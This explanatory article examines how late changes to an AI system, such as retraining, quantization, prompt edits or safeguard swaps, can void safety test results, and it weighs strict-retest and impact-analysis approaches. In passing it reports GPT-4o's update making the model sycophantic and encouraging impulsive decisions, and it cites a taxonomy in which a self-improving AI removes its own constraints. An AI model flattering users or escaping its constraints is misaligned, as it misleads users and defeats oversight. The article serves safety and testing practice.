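# Late changes to an AI system after safety testing

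## What gets tested before release and what can change afterwards

An AI company usually tests a new model before releasing it to the public. Validation is the testing and review meant to show that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. A late change is any change to the system after the main validation, whether shortly before release or once the system is in service. The test results describe the system before the change, so they may not hold for the version people use. This uncertainty is often awkward because the launch is close or has already happened.

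Suppose a company finishes testing a chatbot ten days before launch. The model has refused to help with weapons and has held up against the known tricks for getting round refusals. In the last week, trial users complain that it is curt, so engineers give it a short round of extra training to make it warmer. A second team finds it too expensive to run and compresses it. Someone rewrites a few lines of its standing instructions. Each change has a good reason, and nobody involved thinks they have made a new model. But the safety report published at launch describes the model as it was before these changes, not the version customers will use.

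Real schedules can be about this tight. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave this outside evaluator updated launch candidates eleven days before the public release. (A launch candidate is the full configuration a company proposes to release, including the model, its instructions and its protections.)

### The parts of a deployed system

What people call "the model" is in practice a stack of parts, and a company can change most of them separately.

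The most basic part of an AI system is its weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights, and the developer saves copies of them called checkpoints, or snapshots. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data, also produces new weights. A test result therefore applies to the specific checkpoint that was tested. A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives results from the final checkpoint unless it notes otherwise. Anthropic also runs some tests on a "helpful-only" version without safeguards.

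Engineers can also reduce a model's numerical precision by storing each weight with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run. This is called quantization, and it rounds the weights slightly without any new training. Two companies can therefore serve slightly different versions of the same model. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that the hosting company Together AI serves OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format, while its competitor Groq serves the same weights at a precision it does not disclose.

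The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. Anyone with the right access can edit it in minutes, but its effect can be large. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmful requests in seven languages and counted the replies that did not help with the harm. The share was 94.67% without a system prompt and 99.53% with the prompt that Anthropic uses on its claude.ai website. The prompt therefore cut the share of bad replies by a factor of about eleven, with no change to the weights. (Anthropic grades these replies strictly, and many of the bad ones discouraged drug use but gave too much procedural detail.) Refusals of harmless requests also rose slightly with the prompt, from zero to 0.34%. Anthropic describes the prompt in these tests as "near-final", so it could still have changed before launch.

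Safeguards are protections that a company trains into a model or places around it. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights and differ only in the safeguards around them. The public gets Fable, and vetted users can get Mythos, which has looser safeguards. To stop people using Fable for hacking, Anthropic runs a probe on all traffic. The probe reads the model's internal activity and flags anything that looks related to cyberattacks. Flagged traffic goes to a classifier, a separate model that helps decide whether to block it. Retraining that classifier changes what users can get from Fable even if the weights stay the same.

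Tools let a model act, for instance by searching the web or running code, and retrieval feeds documents or stored memories into the conversation. Changing either can change what the model is able to reach. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on September 3, and on September 29 OpenAI added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same Astra model. An agent that works all day with its own tools can do damage that the same model in a chat window cannot, so we can learn less about it from the earlier chat results.

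When the safeguards flag a request to Fable 5.1, most interfaces route it to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic concluded that Fable's performance on hacking tasks is almost the same as Opus 4.8's, because Opus 4.8 is doing the tasks. If Anthropic changed the fallback model, Fable's behaviour on flagged requests would change too.

The last part is the serving software, which runs the model on hardware. It includes the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model reads, and the settings for how much computation each answer may use. A bug in this software can spoil the output of a model that passed every test.

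Abraham and Bucknall sort changes to all these parts into three layers:

- The model layer covers new weights, quantization and distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one).
- The system layer covers system prompts, classifiers, retrieval, tools, routing, computation budgets and tokenizers.
- The surface layer covers differences between a company's chatbot and its API, the interface through which other firms' software calls the model. It also covers swapping one model for another in the middle of a session.

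They add that current rules apply mainly to the model layer, while many changes after release happen at the system layer. The layers are not ranked by importance, since the elevenfold difference in Anthropic's test came from a part of the system layer.

### The tests, and which parts they reach

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the tests a model update went through at the time. Offline evaluations scored the candidate on fixed sets of questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. Experts then talked to it in what staff called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and tests for deception and made-up facts served more to track progress. OpenAI also checked the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, and it ran red teaming, in which people try to make the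 system misbehave. Finally, it ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of everyone else.

The dangerous-capability tests have grown since. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate assessments for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity, and for AI self-improvement.

How a late change affects these results depends on which parts of the system were running during each test. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra's main benchmarks on harmful requests without the system-level safeguards, as well as its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get past a model's refusals. Anthropic measured Mythos 5.1's hacking ability with safeguards off. Testing without safeguards is meant to show what the model would do if they failed.

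Other tests cover more of the system. OpenAI tested Astra's behaviour with teenagers with its under-18 protections in place. Anthropic had outside red teamers attack Fable 5.1 with its safeguards running. One firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a working attack from Fable alone.

So the same late change can invalidate one test result without affecting another. If a company swaps the classifier the week before launch, its measurements of the bare model are as reliable as before, but the 74 hours of red teaming were done on an old configuration. If it fine-tunes the weights instead, both kinds of result are in doubt. A new system prompt doesn't affect the results of a test that ran without one, though it may change a lot for users.

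Companies do repeat some earlier tests to see whether a change has broken something that worked. These are called regression tests, and OpenAI used them to check Astra against jailbreaks that testers had found in earlier periods. A staged release is similar to an A/B test but larger. The company releases to a small share of users first and widens the release only if results stay acceptable.

### How late changes come about

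The most ordinary source of late changes is probably an approved improvement. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they seem to have made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The offline evaluations and the A/B test had looked good, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy.

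OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, and by Sunday it knew something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began rolling back to the last version known to be acceptable, which took about 24 hours. The prompt edit was itself a late change, made at a different layer of the system from the fault. OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

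A safeguard can change just as fast. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated June 9. By June 11, Anthropic had changed the behavior of the safeguard against using Fable to develop rival frontier models, and had rewritten the card's description of it to match. It also deleted an outdated footnote about the alignment of models that used the old version of the safeguard.

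A system can change by accident, for example when someone loads the wrong checkpoint or a cleanup misses an old settings file. Published scores can also be wrong when the system has not changed, because the test was set up incorrectly. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI corrected Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had misconfigured the original runs.

Tampering is another source of change. An insider might alter the weights or the training data before release, or an outsider might break in afterwards. Unlike with the other sources, the person responsible wants the change to go unnoticed, so the developer won't know to retest the system, even if its rules require a retest after every change.

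Many businesses build on another company's model, and the supplier may change it. Over nineteen months, the Chinese company DeepSeek switched the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases. A hospital or bank that tested a product using that name in the first month would have been running a different model by the last, without changing its own code. Hosting companies can also introduce differences. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, by default applies a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not have.

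DeepSeek at least published release notes. Abraham and Bucknall use the term silent update for a change to a deployed system that materially affects users and that the provider does not disclose or tie to a named version and date. To rule one out, a customer needs a chain of custody, a checkable record linking the system that was tested to the one now being served. This record could include a content hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if any part of the file does. Abraham and Bucknall found no complete chain at any of the nine model providers they scored.

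Finally, a system may change by learning. Some systems keep training on data from their own use. Others store memories of past conversations, which changes the model's input but not its weights. OpenAI reported that in some cases memory made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse. No one approves these changes individually, and there may be no clear point at which the system in use is no longer the one that was tested.

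### An early statement of the problem

The worry is older than chatbots of this kind. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, observed that developers might succeed in building a safe AI and still see it become unsafe later. He sorted the ways an AI could become dangerous by cause and by timing:

| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
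| Before deployment | Someone with access sabotages the software or supplies bad data | Bugs or badly chosen goals in the design | A complete system arrives from an unknown source | A self-improving system develops goals of its own |
| After deployment | Hackers alter the system, or a user orders it to do harm | Undetected faults surface, or the system misreads a command | A hardware defect or cosmic ray flips a bit | A self-improving system removes its own constraints or learns from bad examples |

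Some of his examples are still useful. He wrote that before release, the saboteur could be a programmer, a tester or "even janitor". After release, an attacker might flip a single sign in the formula a system is designed to maximize, so that a program meant to reduce cancer cases tries to increase them. Other examples, such as an AI decoded from an extraterrestrial signal, are less useful now.

The table's two rows divide at deployment, but for late changes the relevant dividing point is the end of validation, which comes earlier. The extra training in the ten-day example would share a cell with flaws in the original design, although it happened too late for the tests to catch its effects. Much of what Yampolskiy put in the cell for mistakes after deployment was in the system all along, and the tests missed it. He was asking how an AI becomes dangerous, not whether its test results still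 apply, and he admitted that the line between his rows gets "very blurry" for systems that improve themselves.

Still, *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, used the scheme as the starting point for its own classification of causes, partly because the scheme was simple and much cited.

People disagree about whether earlier test results still hold after a late change. Some think a company may release only the exact system it tested, so any change requires new tests. Others think the results carry over if the change is small and someone has done a change impact analysis, a review of which earlier safety claims and tests the change could affect. A third view is that tests done before release go out of date whatever the company does, so the company must also monitor the system in use.

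## The view that only the exact tested system may be released

On the strictest of the three views, a test result applies only to the exact system tested. If a company changes the weights, the system prompt or a safeguard after testing, it has a new, untested system. It may still release the old system, but it must test the new one before releasing it.

Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, states the premise that "an evaluation is only valid for the artifact it was run on." Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, had found that compressed models still passed the usual safety checks but produced stereotypes when answering open-ended questions. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a paper on AI systems that modify themselves, similarly says that developers should evaluate an update in the configuration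 they will deploy. Even if the update doesn't change the weights, they have to test it together with the system's stored memory, its workflows and the rules for its tools.

When the change is small, all this can look like pedantry. The case for it is mainly statistical.

### What a clean set of tests proves

Suppose a company sends a model 3,000 test requests, drawn independently from the kind of traffic it expects, and the model handles every one safely. Its true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. The chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.1%, since a model that failed on one request in a thousand would pass them all only about 5% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability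 of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

The p in the formula is the failure rate of one particular model on one particular mix of requests. If the company retrains the model, the new version has its own failure rate, q, and none of the 3,000 tests were run on that version. Estimating q from the test results requires a further assumption about how much the model's behaviour has changed.

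One way to state the premise is as a drift figure. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language models safely, defines drift (D) as the probability that a request gets a different outcome from the new version than from the old, such as being answered, declined or passed to a human. If the outcomes are "safe" and "unsafe", then whenever the new version fails on a request, either the old version also failed on it or the outcome changed. The new version's failure rate, q, can therefore be at most the old version's rate, p, plus D. With p at 0.1% and D at 0.1%, the new version fails on at most 0.2% of requests. With D at 5%, the limit is 5.1%, almost all of which comes from D rather than from the original 3,000 tests.

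The company could measure D by sending fresh requests to both versions. By the same formula, it would need about 3,000 fresh requests, with no change of outcome on any of them, to show with 95% confidence that D is below 0.1%. If it used those 3,000 requests to test the new version directly, a clean result would give a bound of 0.1% instead of 0.2%. The comparison saves work only if checking that two answers match is easier than judging whether one of them is safe.

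The choice of outcomes to compare also matters. As *RADE* acknowledges, the drift figure misses changes in an answer's content if the type of outcome stays the same. For example, two versions might both answer a chemistry question, one with a general explanation and the other with a recipe.

### A small average can hide a complete change

Companies are more likely to have an average than a proper bound on D, and an average can hide a large change on a single prompt. A company might report that, across 1,000 prompts, the chance of a bad answer rose by an average of 0.1 percentage points. This would be true if every prompt became riskier by 0.1 points, or if 999 prompts behaved exactly as before and the last one went from never producing a bad answer to always producing one.

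The two models would fail equally often on random traffic, but an attacker chooses his prompts. He would need about a thousand tries to get one extra bad answer from the first model, while a prompt that works on the second will work every time once he has found it. The prompts whose answers changed may well also have something in common. If requests about weapons make up one in a thousand of the test set, the model could stop refusing them entirely and the average would move by no more than 0.1 points.

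Another possible premise is that the new version is no worse than the old one. Regulators already rely on similar premises. French railway law requires a change to leave the system at least as safe as before, and the US Food and Drug Administration clears some medical devices as substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out how much this premise helps when the assessor is only nearly certain of it.

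Suppose the assessor knows that the old system fails on 0.1% of requests and is 99% confident that the new one is no worse. If the assessor is right, the new failure rate is at most 0.1%, but if not, it could be as high as 100%. The worst-case expected failure rate is therefore 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 100%, or about 1.1%. That is eleven times the old rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the assessor is wrong. Lowering it to 0.2% would require 99.9% confidence. Nobody expects a modest update to produce a model that fails on every request, so the true figure is probably much lower. But the assessor needs evidence to rule out the bad cases, and the obvious way to get it is to test the new system.

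### The dispute over OpenAI's checkpoints

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers had only days with the newer model o3. It also reports that people involved in the process described the testing as less thorough and short of resources.

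Part of the complaint was that OpenAI tested intermediate checkpoints and then went on developing the model. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It also said that automating tests had saved time, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The blogger Zvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, had raised a similar objection to OpenAI's report on its o1 model.

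OpenAI may well have been right that the checkpoints were "nearly identical". But that is the extra premise needed to apply one checkpoint's test statistics to another, and OpenAI's reply, as The Decoder reports it, gave no figure. "Nearly identical" could mean that the weights had barely changed, that the average scores matched, or that almost no request would get a different outcome. Only the last of these would justify applying a safety result to the other checkpoint, and even then someone who holds the strict view would ask which requests were the exceptions.

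The Decoder also describes a case with a much larger gap between the model OpenAI tested and the model it released. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini mentioned that GPT-4o, an older model, could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning. The report gave no such result for any newer model.

Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found that seven publish safety figures and six document substantial re-evaluation for major releases. But none has a complete chain of custody, so customers could not confirm that a provider had followed the strict rule, even if it had done so exactly.

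### The Hyatt Regency walkways

The best-known engineering precedent for the strict view is probably the collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City on July 17, 1981. The walkways hung across the atrium of the hotel, which had been open for about a year. The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) put the toll at 113 dead and 186 injured, and later accounts give 114 dead.

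A second-floor walkway hung directly below a fourth-floor one. In the approved drawings, long steel rods ran from the roof through the beams of the upper walkway to the lower one. Each walkway rested on its own nuts, so the rods carried its weight directly. During construction, the steel fabricator replaced each long rod with two shorter ones. One ran from the roof to the fourth-floor beams, and the other hung from those beams and held up the second-floor walkway. According to *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse*, the change was meant to simplify assembly.

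The roof carried the same total weight as before, but the connection between the fourth-floor beams and the upper rods now had to hold both walkways, which roughly doubled its load. Similarly, if two people grip the same rope, each holds only his own weight, but if one hangs from the other's ankles, the upper person's grip has to hold them both. The investigators concluded that neither the workmanship nor the materials had played a significant part.

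Several people had a chance to stop the change. Stamps on the fabricator's drawings indicate that the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect all reviewed them. STRUCTURE magazine's *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered* adds that a project manager conditionally approved the two-rod version and that the structural engineers wanted a formal change request, which the fabricator never submitted. The engineering firm WJE says that the approval came over the phone and that nobody analysed or tested the new design.

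So a minor change made for convenience left almost everything in the structure as it was but overloaded one kind of connection. The National Bureau of Standards estimated that the connections as originally designed would have held that evening's load, including about 63 people on the two walkways. If the builders had followed the approved drawings, the walkways would probably have stayed up that night.

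Even the original connections would have had only about 60% of the strength expected under the Kansas City building code. Keeping to an approved design, or a tested model, helps only as far as the original approval was sound.

An engineer could have found the doubled load with a hand calculation, so the collapse is at least as good an argument for reviewing changes as for banning them. To justify the strict rule, one must also claim that nobody can do the equivalent calculation for an AI system.

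Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, make this kind of argument about software in general. A bridge designer can identify load as the main stress and build in a margin against it. Software usually has no single main stress to guard against. It fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, and a tiny difference in input can produce a completely different output, so passing a test on one case doesn't guarantee that the software will handle a similar case correctly.

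They were writing about conventional programs. In a neural network, a small enough change in the weights changes the probability of each next word only slightly. But when a model is almost equally likely to refuse or help, even a slight change can switch which it does, and the rest of the answer follows from that. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens. If it turned out to be very rare and easy to predict, the case for the strict view would be much weaker.

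### Whether the old results become worthless

Old test results still provide some evidence about a system after a change, though some people who hold the strict view would call them worthless. In the example from Littlewood and colleagues, the worst-case figure for the new system was 1.1%. An assessor with no information, who thought every failure rate equally likely, would expect a rate of 50%. The difference comes from the old system's record together with a judgement about the change, though the old record is too weak to support the original claim of 0.1%.

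Much of the work behind a test also remains usable after an update. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) treats an evaluation as a chain of links from a score to a claim about real use, and holds that an update requires rechecking only the links it affects. The definitions of the tasks, the scoring method and the evidence about unchanged parts of the workflow can often be kept. Claims about the model's outputs need new evidence if the model has changed materially. The paper agrees with the strict view that evidence about an earlier model does not apply to a new one by default, even if models change so quickly that a proposed use may become impractical.

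A more surprising problem with throwing old results away is that it can be too lenient. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe the testing of software meant to shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The target was 99% confidence that it would fail on fewer than one demand in a thousand, which by their calculation takes 4,602 simulated emergencies in a row without a failure. If a failure stopped the test, engineers would have to fix the fault. One proposal, almost identical to the strict view, was to treat the repaired software as completely new and repeat the same test, since the repair might have introduced a new fault of any size.

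But an early failure is evidence of poor software, and treating the repaired version as new means ignoring it. If the first failure comes on the 1,000th demand, Littlewood and Wright calculate that the next clean run should be 5,635 demands long. If it comes on the very first demand, the run should be 6,634. They also point out that a team which keeps resubmitting a system to the same test will pass eventually, however bad the system is. (Their model assumes that a repair leaves the failure rate where it was. They concede that it makes no allowance for a repair that does serious damage, and that a model which did would have to be stricter still.)

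An AI company that patches one jailbreak after another until its system passes the test suite is in a similar position. The sensible version of the strict view therefore gives the new system no credit for earlier passes but still counts earlier failures against it. People who hold the strict view can accept this fairly easily. They can say that old results help testers decide where to look and how long to test, and that they object only to using those results as permission to release.

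The word "exact" is harder to defend, because a model that searches the web or draws on a growing store of documents is never quite the same system from one day to the next. Supporters of the view can reply that the company should freeze what it controls and vary the rest during testing, so that the results cover a range of conditions. But someone then has to decide which differences matter, which is itself a change impact analysis on a small scale.

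### Urgent fixes

The practical objection is that the rule could keep a dangerous system in service. OpenAI first responded to GPT-4o's sycophancy by editing the system prompt late at night. The strict rule would have required it to test the edited system before releasing it, while people kept using the faulty one.

Rollback is a fairly good answer for holders of this view. The previous version has its own test results, so the rule allows a company to return to it at once, provided the company also restores the earlier prompts and safeguards. A company that expected to follow the strict rule would have reason to keep a tested version ready, so that it could switch faster than OpenAI did.

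They can also argue that urgent fixes deserve more suspicion than other changes. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can worsen reliability. They think the only way to become confident in a fix is to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. They add that in some large systems with a long history of repairs, the next fix is about as likely to do harm as good.

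Rollback doesn't help if the older versions have the same flaw. Suppose someone publishes a jailbreak that works on every model a company has released. The company can leave the flaw unfixed, withdraw the service, or ship a patch that it has tested for only a few hours. Withdrawal might be right if the jailbreak yields instructions for a weapon, but it is much harder to justify if the harm is modest and hospitals depend on the model. In that case the company has to weigh a known danger against the chance that the patch makes things worse, which a rule against releasing anything untested doesn't allow.

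Someone who holds this view could make an exception for such cases. The company would ship the patch, tell its customers that the published safety results no longer describe the system they are using, and immediately begin a full test. This exception gives up the ban on releasing an untested system but keeps the claim about evidence, because the company doesn't present the old results as applying to the new system.

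## The view that test results carry over when a change is small and assessed

Many engineers hold that each test result depends on particular parts of a system, so a change voids only the results that depend on what changed. On this view, a company that makes a late change should work out which results those are, repeat those tests and keep the rest. For example, a company might rewrite the fixed message that its chatbot shows when a safeguard blocks a request. The strict rule would treat the system as untested and require the company to repeat its biology tests, which these engineers would call a waste because those tests never involved the message.

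The main practical argument for this view is that it saves testers' time. Skilled red teamers are scarce, and rechecking what nobody had reason to doubt leaves them less time to test the new part. Requiring a full round of tests for every change may also make releases riskier, because it gives companies good reason to save up changes and ship them together. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update combined several changes. A company that releases one change at a time knows which one to undo if something goes wrong.

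The view combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the change did not touch anything the test covered. If the change is a new classifier and the test was of the bare model, for example, the old result still holds. The second is that the change did touch something the test covered, but barely altered it. Fine-tuning nearly always depends on the second claim, because it changes the model's weights, and almost every test of a model's behaviour runs on those weights. Tracing which parts a test depends on helps little in that case, and the company has to show that the change had only small effects.

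### OpenAI's judgement about o1

OpenAI made an argument of this sort in December 2024 about o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The web version of the system card (OpenAI, 2024) lists two checkpoints, "o1-near-final-checkpoint" and "o1-dec5-release". OpenAI ran its standard safety evaluations on the December 5 release, along with tests of the model's written reasoning and of its behaviour in other languages. It used the near-final checkpoint for the outside red teaming and the tests for dangerous capabilities. Between the two checkpoints, OpenAI did some further training to improve how the model followed formats and instructions, and the base model stayed the same. The company "determined that prior frontier testing results are applicable".

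A reader can learn from this which version each test ran on and what the extra training was for, but OpenAI gave no measurement of what the training did. Better instruction following may affect how dangerous a model is. For example, a model that follows instructions more closely might do better on a capability test that involves working through a long laboratory protocol. OpenAI also treats instruction following as partly a safety matter, since the same card reports whether o1 obeys a developer's message when a user's message contradicts it. The judgement about o1 may still have been correct, and OpenAI may have made comparisons that it didn't publish.

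OpenAI's disclosure was also uneven. The PDF version, OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), warns in the same passage that figures for the model in use "may vary slightly", but omits the list of checkpoints. Outsiders had noticed that o1 scored below the earlier o1-preview on some of OpenAI's own benchmarks. Zvi reproduces a discussion in which people guessed that the cause was too much quantization or less thinking time, among other things. Someone who posts as Roon, writing on OpenAI's side, answered that the company had not run some of the benchmarks on the release version, and added, "not entirely sure why we did not communicate this better".

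OpenAI carried over fewer test results for its next small reasoning model, o3-mini. According to the *o3-mini System Card*, the company kept the conclusions from red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants, all done on a near-final checkpoint, and ran all its other tests on the final model. The tests it didn't repeat need people, which makes them the hardest to redo in the last days before a launch.

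Newer update reports rely even less on old results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers versions of two models, Sol and Luna, that went into ChatGPT on August 6, while the July versions stayed in use in the company's coding product. OpenAI tested the new versions again on harmful requests, jailbreaks, conversations with teenagers and dangerous capabilities, rather than arguing that they were closely related to the July ones. In biology and chemistry, each model crossed OpenAI's warning thresholds on three of the four tests for "High" capability and on neither of the two for the more serious "Critical" level. OpenAI therefore gave the new versions the same risk ratings they would have had if the July ratings had been carried over, and used the same set of safeguards.

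The repeat tests also revealed a problem in long simulated conversations about self-harm, where the August version of Sol did significantly worse than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced in ChatGPT. OpenAI saw no such increase in bad responses when it tried the model on real users. It released the update and promised to investigate why the results differed. Because the comparison was with GPT-5.5 Instant, it doesn't show whether the changes between the July and August versions caused the decline. But OpenAI would not have found the discrepancy if it had relied on its older results.

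OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to its GPT-6 Astra report on September 22, 2026. Fifteen days later it published a separate report on an update to the two models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Its evaluations cover jailbreaks, health, hallucinations, prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads), whether the models obey restrictions, and whether they deceive users. This list is much longer than one would expect if OpenAI had considered the update too small to matter.

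Automation probably explains much of the difference from 2024. When a test can run overnight, rerunning it may take less effort than arguing whether the old result still holds. So the case for carrying results over now matters most for slow evaluations, such as human red teaming, trials with volunteers and studies by outside evaluators.

### How to trace what a change affects

A change impact analysis has to begin during the original tests, before anything changes. For each safety claim, someone records the test that supports it, the version of every part of the system that was running, and the test conditions. Without these records, nobody can tell a month later which results a new system prompt might have invalidated.

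When someone proposes a change, the reviewer records which parts it alters and by how much, then goes through the claims one at a time. In the ten days before launch, the chatbot was trained to be warmer, compressed and given new standing instructions. The claim that it refuses to help with weapons depends on the weights and probably on the instructions, so all three changes could affect it. The claim that a separate classifier catches dangerous requests looks safer, because the classifier wasn't changed. If the classifier reads only what users type, that claim still holds. If it also reads the chatbot's draft answers, it will now read warmer and chattier text than it was tested on, and someone should check that it still works.

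For each claim that the change affects, the reviewer decides how much new evidence is needed. Testers gather that evidence, and a person with the authority to stop the release looks at the results. This approach reduces the work because there are fewer claims to test, but each repeated test may need to be as large as the original. For example, showing that a failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure each time.

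Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether an AI system may be deployed, turns these steps into explicit rules. Each piece of evidence gets a record that lists the parts it depends on and labels each dependency critical, relevant or peripheral. Each change gets a size. A default table then sets the consequence:

| Size of the change | If the evidence depends critically on the changed part | If the part is relevant to it | If the part is peripheral to it |
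|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | Nothing to do | Nothing to do |
| Minor | Retest | Review | Nothing to do |
| Major | Invalid | Retest | Review |

"Review" means that a person confirms the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can keep supporting the current release until a stated deadline, but it can't support any new decision, such as giving the system more powers. This lets a company ship an urgent fix at once, as long as it retests by the deadline. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported goes back to unresolved. If a record lists no dependencies, any change larger than a patch requires a retest, so a team gains nothing by leaving the list blank.

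Srivastava works through an example with a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. A check on the company's server, outside the model, is supposed to reject any refund above a limit. In the example, a reviewer from outside the team forces 60 attempts at an oversized refund and none goes through, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 6%, below the 10% that the company had set for a small pilot. The data are synthetic: Srivastava invented the agent, the tests and every count in order to show how the rules operate. Four hypothetical changes then have these effects on four pieces of evidence:

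| Change | Block on oversized refunds | Monitoring drill | Limits on access to customer data | Drill on speed of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch to the system prompt | None | None | None | None |
| Minor change to the customer-data control | None | None | Retest | None |
| Minor model update | Retest | None | Review | None |
| Major model change | Invalid | Review | Retest | None |

The prompt patch leaves all the test results valid, the minor model update requires one retest and one review, and the major change invalidates the evidence about oversized refunds. After the major change, whoever authorised the agent has to reconsider that decision.

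The results depend on the labels, which are open to argument. Srivastava chose the dependencies to reproduce a table from an earlier specification, so the example can show that the rules give definite answers but not that the labels are right. Srivastava labels the refund evidence as critically dependent on the model. But the server is meant to reject an oversized refund whatever the model writes, so another engineer could reasonably label the model peripheral. With that one label different, a major change to the model would lead to a review instead of voiding the evidence.

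The size of a change is also a matter of judgement. The prompt patch has no effect in the example because the prompt counts as relevant rather than critical to the refund evidence, and because someone called the edit a patch. The elevenfold difference in Anthropic's tests came from adding a whole prompt, and most edits will have a far smaller effect, but the number of words changed may be a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour changes.

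Small patches can also add up, which Srivastava says the method doesn't model. Suppose each patch changes the outcome of at most 0.1% of requests. In the worst case, each patch affects different requests, and after fifty patches up to 5% of requests get a different outcome than in the original tests. If the dependency is only "relevant", none of the fifty patches would have triggered even a review. Srivastava leaves it to each organisation to set a limit on cumulative change. A sensible way to apply the limit is to compare each new version with the last fully tested version, because a comparison with the previous version would show only a small change each time.

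No one has yet tested whether the method leads to better decisions, or whether a large company could keep such records up to date.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies some of the same logic to medical devices. It separates routine changes from those that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, much as AI laws do when they define a "substantial modification", and it normally requires a new application for the second kind. That rule is poorly suited to software that its maker retrains every few months, so in December 2022 Congress explicitly authorized the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

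In its final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices, from December 2024, the FDA asks for three documents. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer expects to make. The second is a protocol for making and testing them, covering the data, retraining, performance tests with their pass marks, and how the update will reach users. The third is an impact assessment, which sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how one change might affect another, and the cumulative effect of all the changes. Srivastava's rules do not address how changes accumulate.

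A 2019 FDA discussion paper uses an imaginary product to show which changes a maker can release without going back to the agency. The software monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The maker and the FDA have agreed that the maker may retrain the software to reduce false alarms, provided that it catches at least as many real emergencies as before. The maker can release a retrained version if it passes the agreed tests. The maker then finds that the software can predict instability fifteen minutes ahead. To advertise this, it has to go back to the FDA, however accurate the predictions are, because the agreed plan doesn't cover the new claim.

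A change also falls outside the plan if it gives the device a new intended use or if the manufacturer departs from the agreed protocol. If a retrained version fails its tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

These plans support a narrower conclusion than OpenAI drew about o1. The regulator's permission carries over, but the old test results don't, and the retrained software has to pass new tests. The manufacturer and the regulator set the pass marks before anyone knows how the new version will score, so the manufacturer can't lower them later to meet a launch date.

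An alarm is also easier to assess than a chatbot, because two or three figures cover most of what matters about it and its maker can say in advance what retraining should change. Nobody could write such a short list of figures for a general-purpose model. An AI company could still write a plan of this kind for its routine changes, such as moving to a particular quantized format or adjusting a classifier's threshold, and send all other changes to a full review.

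### The Boeing 737 MAX

All of these methods depend on somebody classifying the change correctly. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case in which that went wrong.

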